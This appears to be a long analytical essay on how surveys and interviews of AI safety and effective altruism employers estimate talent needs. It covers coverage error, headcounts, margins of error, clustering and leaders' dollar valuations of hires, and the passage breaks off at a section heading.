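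Two employers can both want Iterators and still reject each other's candidates. Nearly all jobs at labs required very strong software skills, because new employees had to work in an enormous existing codebase. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than labs or small organisations did. They particularly liked research that linked current language models to older ideas in AI. The smallest organisations had little use for another Connector, since the founder was usually one already. They were also generally short of money, unlike most of the effective altruism organisations in the 2017 and 2018 surveys.

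By late 2025, MATS was distinguishing more clearly between labs and other employers. Frontier labs employ some people to research safety methods and others to build those methods into products without making the products worse at other things. The implementation jobs require senior engineering skills, and the work can't be studied outside a lab. Labs fill these jobs largely with engineers they already employ, so a lab can have plenty of safety work without wanting many outside applicants.

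Advice from other employers could mislead someone who wants to work at a lab. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' questions in 2025 most often recommended BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship and the MATS programme as ways to gain skills. These may be good choices for someone seeking a research or policy job, but none replaces years of software engineering in industry.

MATS also found that internal headcount rules stopped some larger, well-established organisations from growing when they otherwise could have. MATS does not say whether these were labs, though such rules are much more likely at a big institution than at a non-profit with eight staff. A manager subject to them may have both good candidates and enough money, and would struggle to answer a questionnaire that asked only about talent and funding. Similarly, many organisations told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that neither talent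 nor funding constrained them heavily. 80,000 Hours suggested that some might lack management capacity.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that nearly half of the lab vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security, the protection of computer systems and data. In the three years to March 2026, the board carried 3,654 advertisements for work on AI safety and security, 645 of them from labs. Information security was among the main skills in 314 of the lab advertisements (48.7%), compared with 369 of the other 3,009 (12.3%).

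The figure for all employers is 18.7%, so leaving out the labs would give an estimate 6.4 points too low. The formula gives the same result: 0.177 × (12.3 − 48.7) = −6.4. The error is much smaller than the difference between the two groups because labs placed fewer than a fifth of the advertisements, but it still amounts to a third of the demand for information security.

Leaving out governments would have less effect. Policy was among the main skills in 55% of advertisements from public institutions, but excluding these advertisements would lower the overall figure only from 24% to 21%. The UK's AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 advertisements from public institutions. A third of its vacancies required software engineering, compared with 12% at the other public institutions, so a single respondent from one government office could poorly represent what the others need.

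Job advertisements also miss some roles, since a lab that fills one by moving an engineer from another team may never advertise it. They give little indication of how many people an employer already has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or completely new.

### How many people work for each type of employer

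*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked in AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. It counts in full-time equivalents, so two half-time staff make one. Sorting the organisations in its tables by type of employer gives roughly the following:

| Type of employer | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs, including Meta | 110 | 10% |
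| Universities | 184 | 17% |
| Government | 136 | 12% |
| Non-profits, other companies and independent researchers | 663 | 61% |

Labs, universities and governments together employ 39% of the staff, almost the same as the missing share in the example. Labs alone employ 10%. If a survey left out just the labs and the answers differed as much as in the example, the error would be four points instead of 16.

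These numbers are rough. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what they call an intuitive guess for each organisation. Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. The count lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. The author replied that the count included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and might miss many people who worked on safety some of the time.

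Olson's 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a much higher count. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports her total as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. If that total and the estimates for other employers are right, labs have about 27% of the field's staff, and leaving them out would cause an error of 11 points in the example.

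Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff differ widely. Mentat mentions roughly 200, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical staff and 10 others. Hiring may explain some of this eightfold difference, but more of it probably comes from who is counted as safety staff. Mentat points out that alignment research, policy, testing models for weaknesses and removing abusive content are different jobs, and that Olson's "safety" category has no clear definition. It also mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount during 2026, so the March figures may already be well out of date.

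A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that its estimates for past years were all higher than in the previous edition, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. The author attributed the increase partly to adding more organisations and partly to a simpler method, which gave each organisation its current staff numbers in every past year. Any undercount is probably proportionally larger at labs and universities, where safety researchers work alongside many other people and are harder to identify from outside. If so, it adds to coverage error by understating those employers' share of the field, whereas an equal undercount for every type of employer would leave the shares unchanged.

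### University research

The estimate for universities depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. Many computer scientists work on robustness, which means making models behave reliably in unusual conditions or when someone is trying to trick them. Others work on interpretability. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes robustness research and classifies all 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic under interpretability. But many university groups that do similar work don't call themselves AI safety groups, so a search for AI safety organisations will tend to miss them.

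A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the count measured employment at organisations with an AI safety label and considerably understated the number of people doing AI safety work. He put the centre's own technical safety staff at about 18, while the table listed 10, and noted that many Chinese research groups were missing. The count also overstated some numbers. It listed 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who worked there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

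Fairness research, which deals with problems such as hiring systems that discriminate against women, is harder to classify. People who think of AI safety as preventing serious harm from AI might include it, but those mainly worried about human extinction probably wouldn't.

Suppose a broader definition added 1,000 university researchers, an illustrative number. The university share would rise from 17% to 57%. If 60% of other employers and 20% of university groups named a skill, a survey that left out universities would overstate the overall figure by 7 percentage points under the narrow definition and 23 under the broad one.

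A broader definition of AI safety research would also change estimates of the supply of staff. MATS's interviewees were short of supervisors, but many university professors supervise junior researchers as part of their job. If those who study robustness already count as AI safety researchers, the field has many more supervisors than the surveys suggest. Employers might reasonably reply that few of these professors are interested in the risks the employers work on, or would leave a permanent job. In that case, the shortage would be of professors willing to change their work or employer, and training more beginners would do little to reduce it in the short run.

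### Why labs and universities are hard to survey

Labs have commercial reasons to be careful about discussing staffing. Epoch AI inferred companies' plans from their public vacancies. OpenAI, for instance, had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, while Anthropic had none. A manager who told a surveyor which jobs the lab could not fill might give competitors even more useful information.

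Even a lab employee who is free to talk may know only some of the lab's hiring needs. Safety researchers, security engineers and policy staff often work in different departments, each with its own managers and budget. The 2018 questionnaire asked what kinds of talent "your organisation" would need over the next five years. The respondent from DeepMind could have answered for one safety team or for the whole company, and the results would not show which.

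Professors recruit under different rules. A grant usually pays for a certain number of researchers for a few years, and a department limits how many doctoral students its staff can take. A professor might have ten excellent applicants and room for one. If a questionnaire asks whether the group lacks talent or money, the professor could reasonably answer "neither", because it lacks places, or "money", because a larger grant might pay for more of them. Asking how large a donation would make up for losing a doctoral student would also be odd, since the professor has no authority to accept such a trade.

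In government, legal requirements may limit the pool of candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some public posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy, and that many people in governance work have to live near the government they want to influence. A department could therefore turn away people a non-profit would gladly hire. The review found almost no public information about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations, so there is little to compare the surveys with.

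### Surveys for people who want to work at non-profits

A survey meant to help people find jobs at small non-profits doesn't need to cover labs. 80,000 Hours made a version of this point in 2018, when it wrote that its results represented leaders at the organisations it had listed, which readers could see as a strength or a weakness, and were much less relevant to people who never expected to work there. If small non-profits are the whole target population, leaving out labs causes no coverage error. Including labs could even make the survey less useful, since an applicant to a non-profit with eight staff has little reason to care how many security engineers Google wants to hire.

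This is a good defence of the sample, but 80,000 Hours also used the results to support broader advice. It concluded that the results were consistent with its view that people could do a lot of good in one of its recommended career paths. The paths it had asked about included safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind and AI-related work in the US government. Someone who followed that advice might apply to employers that had supplied two of the 37 respondents.

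Labs can also affect what non-profits report. Both want experienced researchers, and a non-profit may be short of them partly because labs pay more. Its director would be right to tell applicants that experienced researchers are in demand. But a funder who heard only from non-profits might pay for more training when higher salaries would fix the shortage sooner.

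## What a few dozen answers can show

When only a few dozen people answer a survey, chance affects the results even if the survey invited the right employers. Chance matters most when results are close, as they were in a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours that let leaders pick up to six kinds of talent their organisations would need. Operations (work that keeps an organisation running, such as finance and recruitment) and management got 20 mentions each, and generalist research got 19.

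### Margins of error

If all 37 respondents answered the question, 54% of them named operations. The textbook margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of answers)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 37), or 16 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 69%. If someone drew many random samples of 37 from a large population of leaders and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

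The table of skills doesn't show how many people answered, but respondents made 183 choices in total, which at six each takes at least 31 people. The share who named operations was therefore between 54% and 65%. If only 31 people answered, the confidence interval would run from 47% to 79%.

The top three skills are too close to rank on these figures. If two people who named operations had picked generalist research instead, generalist research alone would have come first. The survey gives better evidence about larger gaps. Comparing two skills requires only the people who named exactly one of them. If each of those people had chosen by tossing a coin, the gap would typically be about the square root of their number.

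Operations got 20 mentions, and government and policy expertise got seven. At most 27 people can have named exactly one of the two. If each of them had chosen by coin toss, the typical gap would be at most about 5.2 (the square root of 27), and the actual gap of 13 is at least 2.5 times that. This is good evidence that more of these leaders wanted operations staff than policy expertise. Machine learning expertise got 11 mentions, nine fewer than operations. If people's choices of these two skills were unrelated, that gap would be only about twice the typical gap from coin tosses, which is borderline evidence.

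### The 55 people on the list

These intervals treat the respondents as a small sample from a large population. But 80,000 Hours had asked only 55 people, and 37 of them answered. If a claim is only about those 55, two-thirds of the answers are already in, and the margin shrinks by what statisticians call the finite-population correction:

corrected margin = margin × √((people on the list − people who answered) ÷ (people on the list − 1))

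The square root of 18 ÷ 54 is 0.58, so the margin for operations falls from 16 points to about nine, and the interval becomes 45% to 63%. If all 55 had answered, the margin would be zero.

The correction assumes that the 18 people who didn't answer were a random selection from the list. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of them might have named operations, so the share for the whole list could be anything from 36% to 69%, a range about as wide as the interval for a large population.

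The narrower interval is suitable for claims about the people 80,000 Hours approached, but advice to someone who might work for any AI safety employer needs the wider one, because most of those employers were not on the list. Neither interval accounts for bias in how people got onto the list, since the formulas use only the number of answers and the share of respondents who gave each one.

### Colleagues who answer together

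Four of the 37 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, and three at 80,000 Hours. Colleagues asked what their organisation needs are describing the same workplace and have probably discussed it with one another. A surveyor therefore learns less from a fourth answer from Open Philanthropy than from a first answer from another organisation.

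Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey several patients from each doctor's practice. If all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one of them, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out. The usual adjustment, given in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, is the design effect:

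design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = number of answers ÷ design effect

Here *m* is the average number of respondents per organisation. ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike colleagues' answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' answers and 1 if they are identical.

The 2018 respondents came from 20 named organisations, except for five people with no named employer. Because the groups differ in size, the best value of *m* is the average group size across respondents, which counts Open Philanthropy's group of four once for each of its four members. That average is 1.86. Nobody has published the ICC, but if it were 0.5, the design effect would be 1.43 and the 37 answers would carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. The interval for operations would widen to about 36% to 71%.

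The problem was worse in 2019. Six of CEA's 33 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute. With the same ICC, the 33 answers would be worth about 18 independent ones. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked attendees how much extra funding their organisations could use. It averaged answers from the same organisation and left out one very high answer to avoid double-counting. The total was $86.25 million and the mean $7.84 million, which implies that the figures came from 11 organisations, although the forum had 25 respondents.

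Respondents can also resemble one another without sharing an employer. A reader commenting on CEA's *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* estimated that about half of the 2019 respondents were based in London and another 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jacy Reese, who took the 2017 survey, described a related problem in the comments on its announcement by 80,000 Hours (2017). If he and a member of 80,000 Hours' staff both favoured work on the far future entirely because of one philosopher's calculation of how many beings could live in it, their answers would count as two votes even though they rested on the same argument. The same could happen with staffing if several leaders had read the same article about a shortage of managers. The design effect can correct for this only if someone knows which respondents share a source.

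Some results hold up despite these problems, including the 1.3-point gap between the talent and funding scores of 2018. At least 34 people gave each rating, and the published percentiles suggest that both ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of a little over one point. Even if the two ratings were unrelated and colleagues always gave identical answers, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.6 to 2.0 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Non-response is also less of a worry than it would be if only 25 people had answered. To close the gap, the 21 people on the list who didn't answer would have had to rate funding above talent by an average of about 2.1 points.

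### One answer of about $100 million

The answers to the money questions were much more uneven. In the 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours, the mean compensation for doing without a senior hire for three years was $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier. The median was $1.0 million.

The two means are enough to work out the size of the outlier. If 24 people answered, as the 2018 report states, their answers added up to about $182 million. Without the outlier, the other 23 answers added up to about $83 million, so one person's answer was roughly $100 million, more than half of the total.

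80,000 Hours checked the outlier, found that it wasn't a mistake, and published the mean with and without it. It also argued that a few skewed answers didn't explain the high values, because many respondents had given large figures. This is a fair defence of the median, which would have been much the same if the outlier had been $10 million, but a poor one of the mean. The usual formula would give the mean of $7.6 million a margin of at least $8 million on either side, so the interval would include negative values for a senior employee. That result shows that the formula isn't suitable for answers this uneven.

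The median is safer but still imprecise. With 27 answers, as in 2018, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. The median that year was $3 million, but nine people answered $10 million or more, so the interval extends to at least $10 million.

There is also a good argument for using means. Rethink Priorities focused on them in 2024 because it thought they better captured the total value of hires and the expected value of efforts to find more. Someone deciding whether to fund a programme that places 50 people should care about the total, and a few exceptionally valuable hires could make up much of it but barely affect the median. But in a sample of two or three dozen, the mean depends heavily on whether one of those exceptional cases happens to be included, which makes it less reliable than the median.

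### Weighting by size

80,000 Hours also calculated averages for 2017 that weighted each organisation by its share of the sample's total budget, with that weight split between its respondents. A respondent from GiveWell could carry 10% of the result, or 20% if no one else from GiveWell answered the question.

Weighting makes sense if the aim is to describe where money and jobs are, because an organisation with 100 staff will probably hire more people than one with three. But it reduces the effective sample size. If one of 24 respondents carried 20% of the weight and the other 23 shared the rest equally, the weighted average would be about as precise as an ordinary average of 15 answers.

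Weighting also increased the outlier's effect on the mean. The size-weighted mean for a senior hire was $12.8 million with the outlier and $4.1 million without it. If the outlier was $100 million, that respondent had about 9% of the weight, compared with about 4% in the ordinary mean.

The weighting made little difference to most questions. For instance, leaders estimated that doubling the pool of applicants would let them do 48% more good by the ordinary average and 49% more by the weighted one. For doubling funding, the figures were 36% and 28%. 80,000 Hours dropped the weighting in 2018 because it had taken a lot of time and changed little.

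That year's check on the donation funds gave each organisation one vote. This prevented Open Philanthropy from counting four times, but it also gave a tiny charity the same influence as a large funder. It was a useful check on clustering and could be repeated for the money questions, where 80,000 Hours doesn't mention using it. One vote per organisation would not have removed the $100 million answer of 2017 if that respondent had no colleagues in the sample.

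### Changes from year to year

80,000 Hours described the 2018 answers on the value of hires as very similar to those of 2017. The figures for a senior hire, as the 2018 report gives them, were:

| | 2017 (24 answers) | 2018 (27 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 10th percentile | $0.5 million | $0.38 million |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million |
| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million |

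The highest and lowest answers were similar, but the median tripled while the mean fell by a tenth. A rough calculation from the percentiles suggests that chance alone could make two medians from samples this small and varied differ by a factor of nearly three. The tripling could therefore be noise, or leaders might have come to value senior staff much more. The two surveys can't rule out either explanation, so they are weak evidence that the value stayed the same. The question had also changed, from one about a hire who had not been available to one about a hire who had to stop working.

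Some of the 2017 figures differ between the 2017 and 2018 reports. The mean for a senior hire was $7.6 million in the first report and $8.2 million in the second, and the mean for a junior hire was $1.2 million and then $1.3 million. The talent score went from 2.5 to 2.6 and the funding score from 1.2 to 1.1. Late answers or different weighting might explain this, but 80,000 Hours doesn't say. The differences are small, but they affect the comparison between years. The gap between the talent and funding scores was the same in both years according to the original figures, but narrowed slightly according to the later ones.

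The skills results had more direct consequences for careers. In 2018, 80,000 Hours concluded that the community's greatest needs had stayed fairly constant, which suggested that experience in those areas could be valuable in the long run. But leaders' combined mentions of operations as a need of their own organisations and of the movement had risen from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018. In 2019 the count fell by 16, to about 25 after CEA adjusted for the different samples, and operations dropped from first place to sixth.

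CEA called the 2019 results very similar to those of 2018, with few exceptions, and suggested that the movement might have begun to fix its shortage of operations staff. It also said new respondents might explain some of the changes. The fall was at most about twice its standard error, and with more than 20 skills on the list, chance could easily produce one change that large. A real shortage that eased within a year would look the same. Either way, the 2018 ranking was a poor basis for choosing a skill that takes several years to learn.

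In 2024, Rethink Priorities warned that with so few respondents, its comparison with 2023 could detect only large differences. Suppose 25 people answered in each year, and their answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5. The average answer would have to shift by about 1.2 points for the surveys to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant change. The surveys would usually miss a real shift of half a point, and a reader might conclude that nothing had changed.

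Among the AI safety statements that Rethink Priorities compared, the only significant change was the fall in support for promoting AI safety above the movement's other ideas. If the two groups came from populations with the same views, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about two of every thousand comparisons (p = 0.002). This is strong evidence that the groups differed, though this could be because different people were invited. Small surveys detect only large differences, so the changes they detect tend to look larger than they really are.

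### What 23 or 31 interviews can support

Interviewers usually don't report margins of error, because they want to learn what kinds of problems employers have and how those problems arise. They let the conversation follow what each person brings up, so if 12 of 23 people mention a lack of managers, the other 11 may disagree, or the subject may not have come up.

Researchers judge such studies mainly by saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from interviews, and according to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, others later applied it to interview research more generally. *Practical guidance to qualitative research* describes a common practice of holding two or three more interviews after saturation seems to have been reached, to confirm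 it. No fixed number of interviews is always enough, and Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) note in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* that researchers haven't agreed even on a minimum.

Simple probability gives some idea of what to expect. If interviewees were a random sample, and everyone with a certain need mentioned it, then:

chance of hearing about the need at least once = 1 − (1 − share of employers with the need)^(number of interviews)

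If 10% of employers have a need, the chance of interviewing at least one of them is 91% with 23 interviews and 96% with 31. If 5% have it, the chances are 69% and 80%. The two rounds of MATS interviews were therefore large enough to pick up most common needs, but could easily have missed some rare ones. They were much too small to measure how common each need was. Even if every interviewee had answered the same question and 12 of 23 had said yes, the 95% confidence interval would run from 33% to 71%.

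An interviewer who wants to describe several kinds of employer is more likely to miss needs within each kind. yams and colleagues spoke to people connected with frontier labs, small organisations, growing organisations, independent research, universities and governance. If they divided their 31 interviews evenly, each group got about five. Five interviews have only a 41% chance of turning up a need that 10% of the group share. They were not confident that they had enough information about governance organisations, so they left them out of the analysis. They also found that interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree.

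A reader from Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the report's finding that labs mainly wanted Iterators, the researchers who run experiments quickly. The team's most important vacancy was for managers, and it also depended heavily on research engineers. A co-author replied that this didn't contradict the findings, because a manager makes room for perhaps five to ten more Iterators. A lab could therefore want a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators than managers. This answer is plausible, and it shows that interviews can explain how two needs fit together, which a count of mentions can't. But neither one team's priorities nor a handful of interviews can establish what labs in general want.

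Neither the 2024 report nor MATS's 2025 report says whether the later interviews were still producing new themes. MATS could check this by going through the existing interviews in order and noting when each theme first came up. If the last five added no new themes, the list of needs is probably close to complete for the kinds of people MATS approached.

A broader description of the sample can make the evidence sound stronger. The report on the 2024 study describes a varied group that included social scientists, funders and policy experts, and it contains no claim that every lab was covered. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS later described the study as a survey of 31 leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs of the time. If that were exact, there would be little sampling error for those labs.

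### Agreement between surveys

The surveys agree on a good deal, but how much confidence that adds depends on how much their samples overlapped. The appendix to the 2017 report lists 17 organisations, including DeepMind, which the main text counted under "Other". Sixteen of the 17 appear again in 2018 and supplied 28 of that year's 37 respondents. At least 23 of the 33 respondents in 2019 came from organisations in the 2018 sample.

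Suppose three-quarters of the people in one survey also answered the next, and their answers in the two years had a correlation of 0.8. If the first sample happened to contain unusually many people who were short of managers, the second probably would too. The chance errors in the two averages would have a correlation of about 0.6, so the two surveys together would provide about as much information as 1.25 independent surveys, instead of two.

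The same overlap helps measure change. If someone answered $1 million in 2017 and $3 million in 2018, a change in who was invited can't explain the difference. 80,000 Hours could have compared the answers of people who responded both times and published only the typical change.

Even new respondents may not give independent answers if they have read the earlier results. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the 2017 figures might have influenced the 2018 answers on the value of hires, and said that people had widely discussed and largely accepted such figures. A leader with no idea what a hire is worth may remember that others said $1 million and give a similar answer, so agreement between the surveys would partly reflect how well the first was publicised.

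Interview studies can have a similar problem. Most of the job seekers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* came forward through outreach from the project's first article, which described difficulties in getting suitable people into the field. People who recognised their experience in it were probably more likely to volunteer than people who had found a job easily. The interviewees' accounts may be accurate, but they were likely to support the first article's conclusions whether or not those conclusions held more widely.

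MATS presented its 2025 interviews as an update of the 2024 study, and some findings recurred, including the demand for Iterators. Because both sets of interviewees are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many people or organisations took part twice. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't done so formally, but its impression was that the three types of researcher still described the field well and that demand was shifting between them. A better test would be to compare the 2024 findings with the jobs employers filled over the following year, because that wouldn't rely on asking the same circle of people again.

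## Asking leaders to weigh money against hires

The best-known numbers from the leader surveys are the dollar values that respondents put on their staff. 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. The leaders then said how much compensation they would need to receive today to be indifferent to the loss.

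The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire (mean $7.4 million) and $450,000 for a junior hire (mean $1.05 million). Seven of the 26 people who valued a junior hire said at least $1 million. For the senior hire, respondents typically had in mind a director of operations, director of research or chief executive. The junior jobs they had in mind included research assistant, events organiser and web developer. Most respondents worked at effective altruism organisations that did not specialise in AI, so the figures are only indirect evidence about AI safety employers.

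In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked organisations to imagine that a recent hire had not been available to anyone for another three years. They would have gone without that person from the start and might have hired someone else. The 2018 version asked them to imagine losing a colleague in the middle of a job. Both versions measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment that would make up for a loss, rather than willingness to pay, the most an organisation would spend to get someone.

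### Slow hiring and rejected applicants

Readers soon pointed out that the organisations weren't behaving as if they needed staff this badly. In the forum post *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80000_Hours (2018) acknowledged that the groups surveyed had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year and sometimes turned away candidates who seemed qualified. In the comments on an earlier post, *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), someone who hired for Rethink Priorities and two other charities felt no need to trade hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire and was already rejecting strong applicants. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving, also reported that his organisation was short of money and was confident that it could find good people with more funding.

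Leaders can put a high monetary value on hires and still hire slowly if their organisation can absorb only a few newcomers a year. Suppose an organisation with 20 staff takes on at most three people a year because its managers can't train more. It would give up a lot of money for a better third hire but still reject a good fourth candidate. A bad hire can also demoralise a small team and undo the work of several good ones, so organisations have a reason to be choosy even when the average hire is worth a great deal.

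An organisation that values a hire at $1 million could presumably offer a higher salary. In 2017 80,000 Hours asked some leaders why they didn't. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%, but existing staff would need the raise too, so total costs would rise by about 30%. If that organisation had a budget of $2 million and normally hired five people a year, it would spend an extra $600,000 a year for half a hire, or $1.2 million per extra person. That is slightly more than the 2017 median valuation of a senior hire ($1 million) and nearly five times that of a junior one ($250,000). This calculation omits the small productivity gain the respondent also expected. Still, an organisation could sincerely value its staff as highly as it said and decide not to raise pay.

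Values in the millions aren't absurd in themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* illustrates this with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and moved about $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. If one hire made those recommendations 3% better, the gain would be worth $9 million over three years, or $5.7 million after subtracting $1 million a year for management time and $100,000 a year for salary. The numbers are illustrative, and few organisations direct so much money with so few people.

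### Quick answers and earlier results

The simplest explanation for the high values is that leaders guessed badly. 80,000 Hours had the impression that most respondents spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and thought mistakes had probably pushed the figures up. People can picture losing a good colleague more easily than they can picture how the team would adjust afterwards, or everything it could do with $3 million.

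Some mistakes would have pushed the figures down. A leader might feel uncomfortable naming a huge sum, or worry that it would put off donors. A leader thinking about the next three years could also forget that junior staff may later become managers and train others.

Answers to other questions provide direct evidence of haste. In 2017 many respondents answered one of the harder questions with 1/*x* instead of *x*. 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 how long a delay would make two good hires worth the same as one good hire now. The median answer was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year, so a hire who arrives next year is worth 71% of one who arrives today. A few respondents explained that they had given the second person little value because their organisation didn't need two people with the same skills, which wasn't what 80,000 Hours had meant.

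Respondents in 2018 may also have remembered the figures published the year before and given answers closer to them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Researchers who pooled 53 studies found a moderate correlation between a number people saw beforehand and the value they then stated. The effect was weaker when people said what they would accept, as the 2018 question asked, than when they said what they would pay.

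Respondents don't seem to have copied the 2017 figures, since their answers varied widely and the median for a senior hire tripled between the two surveys. Seeing those figures could still have made very large answers seem normal. That can't explain why answers were already high in 2017, although some respondents may have seen the results of the smaller 2016 survey by then.

### Existing staff and future hires

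A leader who values a recent hire already knows how that person turned out. This is an ex post value, the worth of someone the organisation has found, trained and come to trust. An ex ante value is the expected worth of setting out to hire someone, before anyone knows who will apply or whether the new person will be any good. Roughly:

ex ante value = chance of success × value of a good hire − chance of failure × cost of a bad hire − cost of the search

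Suppose a good hire is worth $1 million, half of all hires work out, a bad hire costs $200,000 in lost time and disruption, and the search costs $100,000. Before the search, the expected value of hiring is $500,000 − $100,000 − $100,000 = $300,000, less than a third of the $1 million at which the leader would value a colleague who had worked out.

The chance that a hire won't work out matters a lot here, and employers can't quickly reduce it. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on a 2018 recruitment round for research analysts. He said that even after a long application process, his team usually couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into an in-office trial.

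The effort of the search alone probably explains less. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff estimated very roughly in the comments that if hiring someone takes a month of senior time, and a senior month is worth five junior months, the search uses up five of the 36 months that a junior hire would work, or 14% of the value. They thought the effort of hiring helped explain why organisations hired slowly, but was not the main reason for the high dollar figures.

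The question's author chose the ex post version deliberately. People asked to recall what they expected of a hire tend to report what they think now, so their answers would not have been truly ex ante. Forecasting the value of the next hire also seemed difficult, because nobody knows how a future search will go. But the author later commented on 80000_Hours' post that the framing had probably been a mistake, because ex ante and ex post values differ much more than most readers realised.

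A commenter called Alex, who had recruited for an organisation outside effective altruism, took the argument further. 80,000 Hours had described the figures as most relevant to someone with a job offer who was considering earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) instead. Alex replied that an organisation still has to do most of the training and trust-building after it makes an offer. Alex therefore saw each new explanation of why hiring is expensive as another reason to earn to give, because donors don't impose those costs.

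80,000 Hours answered that hiring costs also reduce the value of a donation if the organisation spends the money on new staff. That is true, but Alex doubted that organisations would spend it that way. They had explained that they couldn't grow quickly, so they seemed more likely to spend extra donations on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others. Alex's argument seems stronger, at least for organisations already growing about as fast as they can.

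### Management time

Leaders may also have forgotten that losing a hire frees up the manager. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with three candidates who would each take up 10% of a manager's time, which the organisation values at $100,000 a year:

| Candidate | Output per year | Output minus management time | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
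| C | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much value. C adds no value despite producing two-thirds as much as A. An organisation could therefore value A highly and reject C, even though C might look capable.

A leader who forgot about management time would ask for three years of A's output, $450,000, which is three times the right answer of $150,000. (The $450,000 equals the 2018 median for a junior hire only by coincidence, because the inputs are invented.) The difference between A and B over three years is $120,000. So the value of A is $450,000, $150,000 or $120,000, depending on whether the leader accounts for management time and whether B is available.

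People also differ in how much supervision they need. If A needed half as much of the manager's time, A would add $100,000 a year instead of $50,000 for the same output.

Managers' time can be worth more than the salary paid for it, because they could spend it on other useful work. Alex described a case in which a hire would produce $1 million of value but take up senior staff time that could have produced $950,000 on another project. The hire's net contribution is $50,000, so someone who could donate $100,000 would do more good by donating it than by taking the job. 80,000 Hours expected that respondents had at least partly allowed for this, but Alex doubted it, having found that leaders tended to lower their figures only when someone pressed them.

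### The value of another dollar

A leader who asks for $3 million may think that the hire is extremely valuable, or that the organisation has little use for more money. The answer is a ratio:

answer = good done by the hire ÷ good done by one more dollar at that organisation

Suppose a hire does as much good over three years as $300,000 donated to a charity that badly needs it. If the leader's own organisation could use money just as well, the leader should say that a $300,000 donation would make up for losing the hire. If an extra dollar at the organisation would do only a tenth as much good, the answer should be $3 million. The hire is equally valuable in both cases, and a donor could still do as much good as the hire by giving $300,000 to the other charity.

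In theory, leaders should have considered passing money they didn't need on to others, which would bring the answer back to $300,000. 80,000 Hours doubted that many did, because the question offered the compensation to them in particular. It noted that some organisations avoid the problem by capping their reserves.

Large sums make this worse. At the 2017 forum, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good a well-informed donor could do with $1 billion than with $100 million. The median guess among 20 people was 4.5 times as much, which implies that the average dollar would do less than half as much good in the larger sum. Something similar should apply to a small organisation that receives several times its annual budget. The first $500,000 might pay for an important project, while the last $500,000 might sit in a bank account.

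Easy fundraising probably explains only part of the high values. In 2018, 80,000 Hours separately surveyed staff of animal and poverty charities. These staff gave values less than a tenth as high as the main sample's, but rated their organisations' shortage of money about the same. If the usefulness of an extra dollar explained the whole difference, the two groups would probably have rated that shortage quite differently.

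### Differences between candidates

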